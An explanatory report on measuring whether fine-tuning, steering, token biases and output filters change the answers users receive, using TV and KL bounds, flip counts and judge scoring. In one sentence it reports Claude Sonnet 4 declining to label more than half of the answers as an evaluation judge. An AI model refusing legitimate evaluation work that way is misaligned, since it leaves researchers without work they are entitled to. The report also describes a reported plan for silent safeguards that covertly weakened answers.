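# Measuring whether output filters and fine-tuning change the answers users receive

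## How an answer is generated and where it can be altered

A large language model writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and a separate rule picks one. The companies that run these models keep changing them after release. They fine-tune them, which means training them further on chosen examples. They also add output filters, which are mechanisms outside the model's weights that alter, block or replace what the model produces. In this report, an intervention is any such change, the baseline system is the product without it, and the changed system is the product with it.

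A small shift in a model's token probabilities after adding a filter or fine-tuning does not show whether any user got a different answer. The shift may never affect the text, or it may change one early word, which then changes the rest of the answer. A per-token change is a difference between the original and modified systems' probabilities for the next token after the same preceding text. An answer-level change is a difference in the content of the delivered answer or in what it does for the user, judged by a criterion the testers fixed beforehand.

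Customers of the AI company Anthropic encountered this problem in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5 at first described safeguards that would, without telling the user, make the model less effective at helping to build frontier language models. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, with "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended one. After an outcry, the company switched within days to openly passing such requests to an older model, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported. Under the original scheme, a researcher who received a mediocre answer could not have known whether the unmodified model would have given a better one. Nobody can check the claim of "minimal behavioral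 impact" from token probabilities alone, because it is a claim about answers.

### One prompt, step by step

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through an example small enough to follow by hand. A customer-support assistant has received three tokens: refund, order, please. Its next token names one of four actions: look up the order, escalate the case to a human, ask the customer to clarify, or deny the request. A real model would build each name from several smaller tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands.

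The model turns the input into one raw score, or logit, for each candidate. Here the scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Scores can be negative and need not sum to 1, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Before softmax is applied, each score is divided by a setting called temperature, T.

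pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| `ask_clarify` | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| `deny_request` | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Each column is a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. All three columns are computed from the same scores. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, while raising it spreads probability more evenly across the tokens.

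Decoding is the rule that turns these distributions into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it writes `lookup_order` at all three temperatures. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability. At temperature 1, about 64 customers in 100 would have their order looked up, 20 would go to a human, 14 would get a question, and 2 would get a denial.

Many systems remove unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 3, the denial drops out and the other tokens rise to about 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities together reach p. With p = 0.8, only the lookup and the escalation remain, rescaled to 0.76 and 0.24. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains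 that top-p is preferable because a fixed k can keep implausible tokens when the distribution is sharp and remove reasonable ones when it is flat.

Because of this truncation, a reported shift in probabilities may not change the answers users receive. If fine-tuning doubles the probability of `deny_request` from about 2% to 4% and leaves the proportions among the other three tokens unchanged, top-k sampling with k = 3 still excludes `deny_request`, so customers see no difference at this step. A very low temperature can have the opposite effect, because a small change in probabilities that alters which token is most likely makes the output switch almost completely to the new one. The distribution worth comparing is the one the product samples from, after temperature and truncation.

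Once the rule has picked a token, that token joins the input, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. If an intervention changes one token, it alters the input to every later step, even if it never acts again. Models that reason before they answer generate their reasoning in the same way, so an intervention can also change a good deal of text that the user never sees.

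Anyone with the model can compute a next-token distribution exactly, but the distribution over whole answers is too large to write out. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Testers therefore have to estimate the distribution over answers from samples.

People outside the company often have less access. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, limits token probabilities to the 20 most likely tokens at each position and says that support for such settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message saying that reasoning models did not support token probabilities, though GPT-5.1 did return some. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells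 developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. An outside tester of such a product can mostly compare finished answers.

### Four places to intervene

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This can shift the next-token distribution at any position in any answer, including answers on subjects that the new training examples didn't cover. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, one of the methods in Anthropic's original Fable safeguards, trains only a small set of weights, but these can still affect every step of generation.

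A provider can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. It can add instructions to the prompt, or add a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes before its scores. Wang and colleagues group prompting and steering with decoding as control at the time of use, as opposed to control through training. A provider can easily apply such interventions to only some requests, as Anthropic planned to do. Averages can then be misleading, because if an intervention acts on 0.03% of traffic, averaging over all traffic shrinks its effect more than 3,000-fold.

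An intervention can also act later, when each token is chosen. A mask forbids certain tokens, and a penalty makes them less likely. OpenAI's interface lets developers add a bias between −100 and 100 to any token's logit before sampling; −100 effectively bans the token. The interface also has separate penalties for repetition and can hold the output to a fixed data format. Watermarking acts at this stage too, nudging token choices so that a detector can later recognise the text. The model's own scores stay the same until the first changed token enters the text. After that, the same weights process different input.

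The last place an answer can be altered is at the level of the whole response. A classifier, usually a separate model, reads the request or the answer as it is being generated. The system can then block the answer, replace it, or hand the request to a different and usually less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a current version of this process. The user may receive a refusal or another model's answer even if the original model's next-token distributions are unchanged.

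### Two measures of a shift

Top-k sampling left three tokens in the refund example. An intervention could make the lookup slightly less likely by adding a bias of about −0.21 to its logit.

| Token | Baseline system (p) | Changed system (q) | Difference | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.0520 |
| `escalate_case` | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 | −0.0280 |
| `ask_clarify` | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.02 | −0.0187 |

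Total variation, or TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.05

The probability of any event, such as "the next token is not a lookup", differs between the two systems by at most the total variation distance (TV), which here is five percentage points. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

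KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighting each token by its probability in the baseline system:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = 0.0520 − 0.0280 − 0.0187 ≈ 0.0053

KL is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is not symmetric. Swapping the two systems here gives a similar value, 0.0054, but the two directions differ greatly when a token is banned. When top-k sampling removed `deny_request`, a token with probability 0.019, the TV between the full and the truncated distribution was 0.019. The KL divergence from full to truncated is infinite, because the full distribution allows a token that the truncated one gives no chance. In the other direction it is about 0.019. A mask can therefore make KL infinite while barely changing the output. KL is still useful because it adds up over the tokens of a text, which makes it easier to use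 than TV in calculations about whole answers.

Neither number tells a reader whether 0.05 or 0.0053 is a lot. That depends on what the rest of the process does with it.

### From a moved distribution to a changed answer

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, describes three stages by which an intervention changes answers. It shifts the next-token distribution, the shift changes which tokens are chosen, and those changes spread through the rest of the generation and alter the answer. Felicio wrote this about compression, which shrinks a model to save memory, and says that fine-tuning needs checking separately. But the same stages can be used to sort evidence about any intervention that works through the tokens.

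The size of a shift in the distribution does not determine whether the greedy choice changes. In the refund example, TV is 0.05 and greedy decoding still writes `lookup_order`. But if the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, moving one percentage point from the first to the second changes the greedy choice, even though TV is only 0.01. A change in the most likely next token is called a token flip. The number of flips a given shift causes depends heavily on how often the top tokens in the text have nearly equal probabilities.

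A count of token flips does not show whether the answer changed in substance. A flip from "Sure" to "Certainly" at the start of a reply probably makes no difference to the user, but a flip from `lookup_order` to `escalate_case` escalates the customer's case instead of looking up the order. Hydari and Iqbal give an example of two database queries that differ by only a few tokens but return different sets of records, because one selects active records and the other selects active or pending ones. Felicio places the last stage outside the paper's scope and warns that position-by-position statistics do not show how changed choices compound as a model continues generating text.

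Filters on the whole response skip the first two stages. They can change an answer completely while the measured shift in token probabilities is exactly zero, so finding no shift does not show that a filter left the answer unchanged.

Most of the confusion between stages comes from how testers collect data. Under teacher forcing, they feed both systems the same fixed text and record what each would have put next at each position. Neither system's choices are added to the input. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the tester joins the question to a ready-made correct answer and runs the model over both once. Felicio instead uses text written by the baseline model, or natural text. The choice of text matters because the test covers only positions that occur in it. The method is popular because it takes less computation.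 A model can score a whole sequence in one pass but needs one pass per token to write an answer, as *PRISM* (2026) explains.

In free generation, each system writes its own answer, as it does for users. In the refund example, if the changed system now prefers to escalate, teacher forcing on the baseline's answer records one flip and then returns both systems to the lookup, where they may agree on every remaining token. In a fifty-token answer, that looks like a 2% change. In free generation, the changed system continues from its own choice and explains why it is escalating, and the customer is transferred to a human agent. Teacher forcing can also overstate a change by recording a dozen flips between synonyms in an answer whose advice would have been the same under either system.

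Free generation is therefore the test that shows what users receive, but its results are harder to interpret. With random sampling, the baseline system often gives different answers to the same prompt. Greedy decoding does not entirely prevent this. Hydari and Iqbal explain that servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can alter the arithmetic enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Long answers also rarely match word for word, so a tester has to decide which differences count before comparing them.

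## Choosing what counts as a changed answer

A pair of answers can count as changed under one criterion and unchanged under another. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on headphones that broke after six weeks. The shop gives refunds only within 30 days, but its one-year warranty covers a replacement. The baseline system replies, "Sorry, we can only refund purchases within 30 days." The changed system replies, "That's past our 30-day limit for refunds, but your warranty covers a replacement."

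| Criterion | What the tester compares | This pair |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every character | Changed |
| Same meaning | What the answers state, however they word it | Changed: only one mentions the warranty |
| Same decision | The option chosen, a refusal or a recommendation; here, whether the customer gets a refund | Unchanged: both say no |
| Same correctness | Whether the answer is right; here, whether it applies the refund rule properly | Unchanged: both do |
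| Same result for the user | What happens afterwards | Probably changed: one customer claims a replacement |

The first four criteria run from strictest to loosest. Answers that differ in correctness must also differ in decision, meaning and text, but the reverse doesn't hold. The result for the user is usually looser still, because many people get the same result whichever answer they read. But it can detect a difference that a test of decisions or correctness misses, as in the headphones example. Measuring it requires follow-up data, such as user ratings or a record of who claimed a replacement.

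Sorting outputs into categories can shrink the measured distance between two systems but never increase it. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove this for total variation (TV) in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. TV shrinks when rises and falls within a category cancel. In the earlier refund example, TV was 0.05. If the tester cares only whether a human takes over the case, lookup (−0.05) and clarification (+0.02) become one category, whose probability falls by 0.03, and TV drops to 0.03. The same proof applies to whole answers sorted by meaning or decision. It doesn't show that the shift at a single token limits the change in the whole answer, because shifts at many tokens can add up.

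### First-token probabilities and written answers

Reading whole answers is slow, so for multiple-choice questions testers often look at the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its first token. They count the most likely letter as its answer, without having the model write anything.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this shortcut with what models wrote. They tested six models trained to follow instructions: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral. Each model answered 414 opinion-survey questions ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and a trained classifier identified the option given in each written answer. The first-token choice differed from the written one 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the largest.

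Refusals explain part of the gap. The smallest Llama 2 refused 51.4% of the time, and a written refusal may not begin with an option letter, so the shortcut can miss it. But many mismatches involved no refusal. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, the same model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. The newer Mistral 7B scored almost the same by both methods, 53.6% by written answers and 53.2% by first tokens, although the methods disagreed on 10.2% of its answers.

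In *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by largely the same team, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how easily each kind of answer changes. They added typos to questions, swapped letters and words, and reordered the options. They measured the spread of a model's answers as entropy, which is 0 bits if the answer is always the same and 2 bits if answers are spread evenly over four options. When the options were reordered, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.04 bits for first-token answers and 0.68 for written answers. For Mistral 7B, whose first tokens usually matched its text, both figures were 0.52. First-token readings may therefore exaggerate an intervention's effect as well as miss it, since an intervention too weak to change the written answer can still change how the model ranks the option letters.

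Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that the most likely first token was an option letter for 85.9% of MMLU questions with Qwen-2-7B, but only 9.5% with Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7% with Phi-4. Even when the first token is a letter, it may not be the model's answer, because a reply such as "A possible answer could be C" begins with A. Their remedy is to start the model's reply with words such as "my answer is", which raised the share of valid letters to 99.3% for Llama but only 41.2% for Phi-4. This method also measures a reply that the tester began, which is not the reply a user gets.

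Comparing the probabilities of only the permitted answers produces a score even when the model is about to write something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a reply. In 118 of 120 trials with Qwen3-4B, the most likely next token was an option letter, because the model had started answering the multiple-choice question itself. The five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, but they looked like an ordinary forecast once rescaled to sum to 1. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance. Guo and colleagues advise testers to check the combined probability of the permitted answers, the most likely token overall, and what the model writes when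 left to continue.

A large shift in the first token can also leave the outcome unchanged. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on school maths problems, and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. When the researchers forced the model to begin with less likely tokens, its share of correct solutions stayed nearly the same. An intervention could therefore replace the usual first token almost every time, giving a first-token TV close to 1, and barely affect correctness. But testers can't assume this, because for the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, correctness fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth.

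Questions without a right answer show the same weakness. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten models predict people's answers to political surveys, and varied the order of the options and whether they had letters. They used a kappa score to measure how often a model kept to the same option, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Among the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, compared with 0.76 for letting the model write freely and then classifying the text, and 0.74 for making it write one of the options in a fixed format. A tester can therefore keep a fixed list of options, provided the model writes its choice.

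Models can still answer questions with fixed options differently from the open questions that users ask. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and collected both ratings from 1 to 5 and written paragraphs. On a sample of 20 scenarios, no model's ratings differed significantly from those of four human annotators. The written answers of nine of the eleven models did differ significantly, mostly because they endorsed the restrictions more often. The result is preliminary because there were so few scenarios and annotators, but it is a reason to test a chat product with open questions.

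### Answers that flip while accuracy stays the same

Testers also compare accuracy before and after an intervention, but gains and losses cancel out. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and afterward gets 50 of those wrong and 50 others right, its accuracy is still 60%, even though 100 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this pattern in models compressed by quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original model's for most methods, models and tasks, but under one 4-bit scheme, 8–16% of MMLU answers switched between right and wrong. On PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical common sense, 3–6% did. The researchers call these switches flips and don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting those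 too would raise the MMLU figures by 43%, so a test that counts every changed answer would find more change than one that only checks correctness.

Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils, even though a right answer to a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer must change to the single right one. Dutta and colleagues traced this balance to the margin between a model's two most likely options. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong. Noise from compression overturns smaller margins more easily, so the 4-bit version changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones.

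The MMLU flips are changes in the first-token choice, so they don't show how many written answers changed. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is a better guide because the models wrote out their solutions. On GSM8K, 12–30% of answers flipped under an 8-bit and a 4-bit scheme. To attribute such flips to an intervention, a tester must also know the noise floor, which is how much the baseline's answers vary between repeated runs.

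A count of zero flips can mislead too. Qamar and colleagues compressed two small models that answered "True" to every question in BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers. Accuracy stayed at 62.2% and no answer flipped at any level of compression. When a model always gives the same answer on a test, its answers aren't much use for detecting changes in its behaviour. For a larger model, Teuken 7B, three measures gave different impressions of how much the same compression had changed it. Accuracy on PIQA fell by 0.2 points, 4.84% of answers flipped, and TV between the next-token distributions was 0.56.

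Flips also need a direction. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split them into leapfrogs, where only the changed model is right, and drops, where only the original is. With V flips among N questions, of which a fraction f are leapfrogs, the score changes as follows:

changed score = baseline score + V(2f − 1) / N

With 100 flips in 1,000 questions, the score stays put if half are leapfrogs and falls by two percentage points if 40% are.

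Nikolić and colleagues then tested whether KL divergence from the original model predicts quality, using 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2 on tasks such as coding, maths and following instructions. Across all versions, those with higher KL tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among versions close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and the second was too weak to distinguish from zero. In that group, KL still correlated with the number of flips (0.94 and 0.55), but it did not reliably predict whether the flips were gains or losses.

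The researchers defined "close to the original" by a KL cut-off below which the correlation with quality was not significant, which is partly circular. But the result held when they instead used every version that kept at least 99% of the original's score. Each group had only 16 to 22 versions, so they could have missed a modest correlation. Also, unlike fine-tuning and filtering, compression isn't designed to push answers in a particular direction. Gains and losses are less likely to balance after a deliberate intervention.

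### A fine-tuning study in which refusals barely moved

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four small models on chat answers that people had preferred for being helpful, harmless or a mixture of the two. They saved copies of each model during training and compared the next-token distributions of consecutive copies. The distributions changed, but in three of the models the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed near 2–3% throughout.

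Those three were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, already had instruction tuning, and its refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on which of the three kinds of training data was used. The same training recipe therefore raised the chosen outcome, the refusal rate, in one model but barely changed it in the others.

This is good evidence that next-token distributions can shift without a visible change in refusals, but weak evidence that the answers stayed the same. The researchers measured refusals on 60 prompts, so a rate of 2–3% amounts to one or two refusals, and they let the models write at most 64 tokens. The answers could also have become more useful or more dangerous without turning into refusals, which the researchers could have detected only by comparing what the answers said.

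### What to write down before testing

A tester who picks the criterion for a changed answer after seeing the results can nearly always find one that supports the conclusion they hoped for. Testers should write down the criterion beforehand, along with the comparison system, the prompts, the decoding settings and the smallest difference that would matter.

The comparison system should differ from the changed system only in the intervention. For a filter, that means the same model with the same instructions and the filter switched off. A comparison with last month's product would also include the effects of every other update since then. If the system falls back to a weaker model, that model's answers can be compared with the original model's to measure what users lost, and with a plain refusal to measure how much the fallback helped.

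Prompts drawn from real traffic show how often an intervention affects users, while prompts on sensitive topics show what it does where the provider meant it to act. Answers change most easily on borderline prompts, where the model is almost evenly split between two options. These prompts reveal a change with a smaller sample but exaggerate how common it is, so a tester should report each group separately. The tester should also plan which languages to cover, because a test in one language may reveal little about the answers users of another receive. On Samway and colleagues' five-point scale, GPT-3.5's average endorsement of restrictions was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

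The test should use the live product's decoding settings, including the temperature, the truncation rule, the length limit and whether the model reasons before answering. Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat, but it leaves out the variety users see when the product samples its answers. A short length limit can cut off a warning or reversal that comes later in the answer.

The smallest difference that matters depends on its consequences. A shop with 100,000 refund requests a month might accept new wording in every reply but not 500 extra wrongful denials. Its threshold for denials is therefore half a percentage point, which determines how many answers the test needs. The shop should also decide whether the threshold applies to the net change or to every decision that changes in either direction. With a net limit, the product would pass even if 2,000 customers lost refunds they were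 owed, as long as 2,000 others gained theirs.

### Scoring sameness of meaning

Software can check whether two texts are identical and often whether a maths answer is right. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing takes a judge, either a person or a language model that labels other models' answers. The judge should see the prompt and both answers, in random order and with no sign of which system wrote which. A narrow question, such as "Would a customer who followed these two answers do anything differently?", is easier to answer consistently than a request to rate similarity from 1 to 5. The labels must also cover refusals and answers that commit to nothing. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues gave their classifier one label for refusals, another for "I do not know" and a third for "No correct answer".

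Two people should first label the same sample independently, because their disagreement shows how well anyone can apply the criterion. Raw agreement flatters them, since some of it would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Samway and colleagues had two people rate 100 written answers on their five-point scale. They gave the same rating 56% of the time and came within one point 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. Those figures imply that chance alone would produce about 23% agreement. The judge, GPT-4.1, differed from either person by two or more points on only four answers. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human rater on this scale, but the scale is poorly suited to detecting small changes because people so often differ by a point. The team first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but it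 declined to label more than half of the answers. Missing labels also count as judge error, especially if they cluster on the sensitive prompts under test.

Agreement can be much higher when the question is more specific. Guo and colleagues asked whether a piece of output carried out a particular instruction. Three people labelled 100 outputs without seeing the labels given by the judge, Grok 4.6. They were unanimous on 99, and the judge agreed with them on all 99.

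Judges also do better with a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that recent models, even small ones, agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other when given a correct reference answer, but agreed poorly without one. In a test for changed answers, the baseline's reply can serve as the reference, though the study did not test that use. Scoring each reply separately is riskier. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations out of ten, one compressed version of Llama 2 13B scored 6.862 against the original's 6.515, a rise they attributed to noise in the grading. Compressing Llama 2 70B lowered its score by only about 0.4 points, but when they read the answers, they found wrong physics and ignored instructions that the original had handled correctly.

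Even an accurate judge can swamp a rare change. Suppose an intervention truly changes the meaning of 2% of answers, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the unchanged pairs. It will report a change in 0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% ≈ 4.7% of answers, and most of its reports will be false alarms. If the tester knows both error rates, they can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.02

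To estimate those rates, people need to label a random sample of the pairs the judge called unchanged as well as those it flagged. Labelling only the flagged pairs would reveal false alarms but none of the changes the judge missed. It also helps to include pairs whose correct label is already known, such as an answer paired with a careful paraphrase or with a copy that has one fact altered.

The same applies to simpler tools for reading answers. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues found that matching text patterns identified the chosen option correctly only 55% of the time, while a small model trained on about 1,000 labelled answers was correct 99% of the time. A tool's accuracy can also depend on the style of the answers, so the tester must check it on both systems. Nikolić and colleagues had this problem when testing Qwen3.6 on MMLU. The model was told to give only a letter but began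 to reason instead, and the scoring software often failed to find its choice and marked it wrong. The original model did this too, so the fault lowered every version's score. If only the changed system had begun to reason aloud, its lower score would have wrongly suggested a loss of knowledge.

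## Calculating how far a per-token change can carry

A tester who has defined what counts as a changed answer can calculate how much a shift in token probabilities could affect the answers. The result depends on how much probability moves between tokens and how much the answers that follow each token differ.

Suppose the tester wants to know how often a model answers "yes" to some question. At one position, an intervention moves two percentage points of probability from one token to another, a total variation (TV) of 0.02. If the baseline system goes on to answer "yes" 70% of the time after the first token and 68% after the second, the shift lowers the chance of "yes" by 0.02 × (0.70 − 0.68) = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points. If the two tokens instead lead to "yes" 95% and 10% of the time, the same shift lowers it by 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

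### The exact formula

Most interventions shift probabilities at many positions. To add up their effects, imagine that the changed system writes the first t tokens of an answer and the baseline system finishes it. When t is zero, the baseline writes everything, and when t is the full length, the changed system does. Raising t by one hands over a single token, so the chance of "yes" changes only through that token's probabilities. The sum of these steps is the whole difference between the two systems:

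Q(yes) − P(yes) = Σₜ E_q [ Σᵥ (q(v | s) − p(v | s)) × B(s, v) ]

P(yes) and Q(yes) are the chances of "yes" under the baseline and changed systems, and p and q are those systems' next-token distributions. The text before position t is s, and E_q is the average over texts the changed system writes. B(s, v) is the baseline's chance of reaching "yes" once token v follows s.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outputs, call this the performance difference identity and credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002). *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models whose answers earn a reward between 0 and 1. If every text that reaches the chosen answer earns 1 and every other text earns 0, the average reward is the answer's probability.

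In the refund assistant example, the intervention lowered the probability of a lookup from 0.65 to 0.60, and raised that of escalation from 0.21 to 0.24 and clarification from 0.14 to 0.16. Suppose that under the baseline, customers get a refund 50% of the time after a lookup, 60% after an escalation and 50% after a clarification. The change at the first token then adds −0.05 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, to the refund rate.

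Suppose the intervention also acts on the token after an escalation. That token marks the case as either a product fault, which leads to a refund 80% of the time, or a change of mind, which leads to one 30% of the time. The baseline picks "fault" in 60% of escalations and the changed system in 50%, so the refund rate after an escalation falls by 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.30), or 5 points. The changed system escalates 24% of the time, so this position contributes −1.2 points to the overall refund rate. The total change is −0.9 points, which matches the drop from 52.1% to 51.2% when the refund rates are calculated directly.

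If the tester had weighted the second position by the baseline's 21% escalations, the total would have been −0.75 points. The error is small here, but it grows when the changed system often writes openings that the baseline rarely writes. Li and colleagues bound this shortcut's error for a text of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of up to 0.0001 nats at each token. The classical bound is 1,677, which is useless for a probability that cannot exceed 1. Their best bound, which also assumes a total KL divergence of only 0.01 nats over the whole text, is 8.2, which is still above 1.

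An exact calculation can start from stored baseline answers. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity with the roles reversed, so the baseline writes the opening and the changed system finishes the text. Either version requires generating many continuations from each candidate token, which is the step that takes the most computation in experiments that replace tokens.

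Even without those continuations, the formula shows where a shift cannot matter, because each position contributes at most its TV multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest B among the possible next tokens. Once the answer is settled, every token has the same B and the gap is zero, so an intervention could rewrite the closing pleasantries of every reply without changing any decision. Contributions from different positions can also cancel, because some shifts favour "yes" and others "no".

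### Bounds on any answer

Even if nobody has measured how token changes affect the rest of the text, a tester can calculate a worst case. Qi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance (TV) between two systems' whole texts is at most the sum of the average TVs at each position. If the average TV is 0.005 at each of 300 tokens, the sum is 1.5, which rules nothing out because TV never exceeds 1.

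KL divergence often gives a better limit, through three standard results that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) collects with references to a textbook by Cover and Thomas. The first is the chain rule. The KL divergence between whole texts equals the sum of the average KL divergences at each position. The second is the data-processing inequality, by which sorting texts into answers cannot increase KL. Qamar and colleagues proved the same for TV. The third, Pinsker's inequality, converts KL into a limit on TV:

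TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the average KL is 0.0001 nats per token, a text of 300 tokens has a total of 0.03 nats. The TV between the two systems' texts is then at most √0.015 ≈ 0.12, so the probability of any answer to that prompt can change by at most about 12 percentage points. This calculation sums the KL over the text before applying Pinsker's inequality. Applying the inequality to each token first gives a TV of up to 0.0071 per token, or 2.1 over the text, which is again too large to rule anything out.

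The two directions of KL require different samples. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves the chain rule for KL from the changed system to the baseline, averaging over texts the changed system writes. *VeriCache* (2026) proves it in the other direction, averaging over texts the baseline writes. Teacher forcing can therefore estimate the KL between whole texts correctly, provided the tester scores both systems on answers randomly sampled from the baseline. Greedy answers and ready-made texts are unsuitable because the baseline does not produce them in the right proportions. To handle answers of different lengths, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) treats a finished answer as repeating its end marker up to a fixed length, and the extra positions add nothing to the KL.

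Neither TV nor KL always gives the tighter limit. The table below shows both limits for two interventions, each of which repeats a single shift at all 300 positions, whatever came before. One raises the first of two equally likely tokens from 50% to 50.5%. The other raises a rare token from 0.001% to 0.1%.

| Shift at each position | Limit from adding TV | Limit from adding KL | Largest real shift in any answer |
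|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50.5% | None | 8.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 0.001% to 0.1% | 29.7 points | 74 points | 25.6 points |

In the first case, the property of answers whose probability changes most is that the first token appears more than half the time. In the second, it is that the rare token appears at least once, which rises from 0.3% to 26%. A rare token can therefore become common in answers while remaining very unlikely at any one position. Li and colleagues explain that Pinsker's inequality is loose when a few tokens account for the divergence, as in the second case. Both limits are valid, so the tester can use the smaller one.

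The tester can tighten the KL limit for an answer that the baseline rarely gives. Sorting texts into "gives this answer" and "doesn't" leaves only two outcomes, for which *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) writes KL as:

KL(u‖v) = u ln(u / v) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u) / (1 − v))

Here v is the answer's probability under the baseline and u is its probability under the changed system. If v is 1% and the total KL from the changed system to the baseline is 0.03 nats, the two-outcome formula limits u to at most about 4.3%, while Pinsker's inequality alone allows 13%. The two-outcome formula is therefore the better choice for a provider worried about a rare harmful answer.

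For an intervention that adds a bias to logits, the tester can calculate a limit without seeing any of the model's probabilities. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove bounds that depend only on the temperature T and the span, which is the largest change to any logit minus the smallest:

TV ≤ tanh(span / 4T) and KL ≤ span² / 8T²

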